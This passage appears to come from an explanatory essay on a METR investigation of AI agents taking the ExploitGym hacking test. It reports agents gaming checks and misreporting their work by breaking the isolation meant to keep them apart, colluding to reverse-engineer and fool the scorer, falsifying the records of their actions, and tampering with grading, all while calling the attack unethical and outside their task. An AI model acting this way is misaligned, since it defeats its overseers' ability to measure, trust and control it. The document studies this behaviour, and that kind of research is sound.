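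The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, which the creators had not intended. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

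An obvious guess is that the agents hoped to steal the answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Several pieces of evidence favour this motive:

- Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had no need to steal flags from anyone.
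- They did not simply submit those flags. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.
- They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought that having seen it would disqualify them.
- Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a legitimate solution was not something they expected to find.

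The agents' belief about the scorer was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The case is unusually informative because someone who assumed that the agents only wanted flags would have expected them to submit and stop. Their persistence makes sense if they wanted a passing score and were wrong about how to get one, which is the kind of explanation Dennett's intentional stance was designed to give.

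In their other projects, some agents tried to replace the program under attack with an easier one, some to alter the records of what they had done, and some to interfere with the grading. These projects have little in common except that each might have led to a pass, so they also satisfy Bennett's condition for explaining behaviour by a goal. They went on for days, so they do not look like the random errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks. They look more like the reward hacking that those researchers recommended worrying about.

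METR also relied on the agents' written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues point out that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions. There is some reason to trust it in this case, because the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, which openly discussed how to fool the scorer. They also wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

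The coordinators' messages are better evidence about the purpose of the attack than the fact that 700 agents took part, because the agents did not decide independently. About 95% of them were copies of one experimental model, and they were reading one another's messages. Some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that joined because another asked it to may have had no view about the scorer.

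METR also had to use AI agents to analyse most of the records, which were too long for three people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attackers, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. The investigators warn that this may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. It is less likely to have affected the main conclusion, because the attackers' ability to produce flags did not depend on how their reasoning was interpreted.

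The evidence is less clear about whose success the agents were pursuing. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information, which does not fit a motive of passing their own tests. However, recruiters often approached agents that had little of their budget left, and urged at least one to help on the grounds that it had already seen its flag and so had nothing to lose. METR reports a general inclination to help peers, but an agent with nothing to lose might also have helped only because another agent asked. A better test would make the same request of an agent that had a good chance of passing honestly. If that agent agreed, a second test could leave out the request and check whether the agent still gave up its chance when it knew only that the others would benefit.
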